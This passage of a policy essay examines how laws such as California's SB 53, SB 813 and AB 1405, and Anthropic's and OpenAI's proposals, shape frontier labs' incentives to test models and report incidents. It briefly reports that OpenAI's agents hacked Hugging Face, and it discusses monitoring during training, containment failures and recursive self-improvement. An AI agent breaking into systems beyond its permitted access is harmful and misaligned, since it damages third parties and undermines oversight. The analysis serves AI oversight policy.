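| The pilot filed more than 10 days after the event or after learning of it | Yes, if the lab also has to search for incidents regularly |

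If a law waived penalties for labs that report a problem within 10 days of discovering it, a lab that rarely searched for problems could still qualify. SB 53's reporting deadline also runs from discovery. A law could instead limit the waiver to labs that search at least monthly with a method the regulator has approved. This could reward searching, because a lab that found a problem itself would be safer from penalties than one that waited for an outsider to find it.

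NASA's system protects individuals, while a separate FAA programme covers airlines and other companies. An airline can avoid a fine by reporting an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and make a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA programme is probably the better model for a lab that discovers it has skipped a promised test, because the lab would have to run the test as well as admit the omission.

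A waiver is only worth as much as the penalty it removes. A suspension can stop a pilot from working, whereas SB 53's maximum fine of a million dollars matters little to a large lab. The waiver also wouldn't protect the lab from lost customers or private lawsuits. Suppose state penalties made up 10 of the publication cost of 30 in the earlier example. Waiving them would reduce the average cost of testing from 13 to 10, below the cost of not testing. If state penalties made up only 1 of the 30, waiving them would reduce the average cost of testing to 12.7, and the lab still wouldn't test.

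Protection from private lawsuits would be worth more, and early versions of SB 813 offered it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first proposal gave a developer a defence against liability if a state-approved organisation had certified its model. A later version only presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, which injured people could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

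Protection for certified models would have rewarded labs more for passing a test than for finding a problem. Labs would have had a reason to choose lenient certifiers, and people injured by a certified model would have found it harder to win compensation. In its framework, Anthropic also rejects such protection, stating that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity under state law.

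An AI version of NASA's system also would not show how common incidents are. Filing is voluntary in aviation, so the number of reports depends on both how often people make mistakes and how willing they are to file.

### Independent testers with their own access

A tester who needs a lab's invitation can lose access by being too critical. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. Under Anthropic's June framework, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would receive the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, then publish a review of the report's analysis. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the report and the lab's conduct during the review. These rules would make weak elicitation and selective disclosure easier to expose.

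Wider access also has drawbacks. Each extra person who handles a model without safeguards is a security risk, and outside tests can delay a release. Qualified testers are also scarce. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". An early version of SB 53 required annual outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement. By July 2026, California had not passed a law requiring independent audits of AI.

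SB 813 aims to create a supply of qualified testers without requiring anyone to hire them. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company being assessed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The law gives labs only a weak incentive to test, through the possible value of an assessment to customers or in court. SB 813 could matter more if another law, such as one based on the November recommendations, required labs to use these organisations.

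AB 1405 regulates the people who audit compliance with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state, which will publish their methods and accept complaints against them. They can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated in *AB 1405* (2025) that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law makes audits more trustworthy but doesn't require any, so it mainly improves reporting.

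Both laws let the company being assessed pay the assessor, and SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result. But the assessor's future business can still depend on the result. Suppose a lab rehires a lenient assessor 90 per cent of the time each year and a strict one 60 per cent of the time. The lenient assessor can expect ten years of contracts and the strict one two and a half, so the lenient one earns four times as much even though no fee depends on a result.

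Anthropic's leaked bill has the same weakness and fewer protections against it. Under the bill as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours.

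Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, which would set standards for evaluators and require them to be licensed.

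Anthropic's draft bill falls well short of the company's June framework on evaluators, although a spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the bill represented the framework's proposals. The framework recommended published standards, public or pooled funding, and exploring a licensing system. It also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to labs, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If an outside body assigned evaluators, a strict evaluator would have less reason to fear losing its next contract.

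Researchers who test public models without an invitation may break a company's terms of use by trying to get past a model's safeguards, so they could lose their accounts or face legal claims if they report a flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote before SB 53 passed, called for legal protection for outside evaluators, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. Such protection would encourage testing by people who have no product to sell. It would need limits, because a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Lawmakers could require researchers to report flaws to the company promptly and avoid harming users.

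### Whistleblower protection

Outside testers can find a danger that a lab missed, but they rarely learn that a manager cancelled a test. Employees may know, so protecting those who report it makes it riskier for a lab to skip tests deliberately.

Ganz and Koch explain that SB 53 protects all employees from retaliation if they report that their company is violating the law or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller group, whose jobs involve critical safety incidents, is also protected when reporting the risk itself. If a manager cancels a virus-planning trial that the company's framework promised, any employee could report a violation. Without that promise, cancelling the trial may break no rule, and an employee outside the smaller group may have no protected complaint. A duty to run tests would therefore also strengthen whistleblower protection.

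Ganz and Koch object that the law relies too heavily on individuals who may risk their careers. They also report that legislators removed protection for outside evaluation organisations shortly before the bill passed. Without that protection, a confidentiality agreement could stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger the lab had ignored. AB 1405 doesn't close this gap, because it protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor broke the rules, but not when they report a danger in a client's model.

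The law could also lead a lab to restrict who sees test results, so that fewer people could report them. Requiring labs to keep records of cancelled tests would make complaints easier to verify and might discourage labs from relying on secrecy.

### Models used only inside the lab

Outsiders are least likely to find a danger in a model that a lab uses only in-house, and SB 53 doesn't itself require the lab to assess such a model. A lab can therefore use a model to write its code for months before anyone outside learns what the model can do.

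Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but now favours compatible state laws that could become the basis of a national standard.

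This proposal requires labs to look for incidents, and it covers the period when they would otherwise have the least reason to look. But if reports lead only to penalties and bad publicity, labs will have a reason to choose monitors that find little. The requirement would work better with a minimum standard for monitors and an aviation-style waiver of penalties for incidents the monitors find. Continuous monitoring is also harder for new competitors to afford than for large labs.

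Running a full evaluation at every stage of training would be impractical. Suppose a lab saves a version of its model every week during a 13-week training run, and a full evaluation takes four weeks. The lab would have to run up to four evaluations at once, and the model would have changed before each one finished. It could instead run short automated tests every week and a full evaluation only after a large jump in the scores. California recommends independent testing during training, which would need a similar rule and secure access for the testers.

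The state recommendations also call for transparency about automated AI research and for the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Anthropic's draft bill also covers automated research, and Hashim considers its provisions on that and on containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's.

### What the current proposals reward

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi co-wrote, is mainly a guide to making laws like SB 53 work. It accepts that companies know the most about their models, and proposes that they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while governments check their claims. It calls on California to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California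 office that receives incident reports, so the report reflects the views of people close to both the companies and the state.

| Proposal | Main effect on testing | Looking or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | Compulsory independent testing; wider incident reporting | Looking, through the testing. The wider incident reporting alone rewards only reporting |
| SB 813 | Criteria for outside verifiers by 2028 | Looking, but weakly, because it is voluntary |
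| AB 1405 | Registered auditors from 2029 | Reporting |
| *Trust but Verify* | Better disclosure, checked by government | Mainly reporting, though checks could expose weak tests |
| OpenAI's request | Monitoring during training and evaluation | Looking |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Periodic outside evaluation | Looking, though labs could choose lenient evaluators |

A regulator's power to act on a bad result also affects the incentive to test. California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so a lab would have more to lose from a dangerous finding. A lab that controlled its own tests would then have more reason to avoid or weaken them. The recommendations partly prevent this by requiring independent testing. If legislators adopted the shutdown power without this requirement, they could make labs less willing to test.

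Anthropic's bill takes the opposite approach. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. According to Hashim, the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A lab would have less to fear from a bad test result, but the public would gain less from it, because the government could rarely use the result to stop a release.

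The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough". California may change its own rules before Congress acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.
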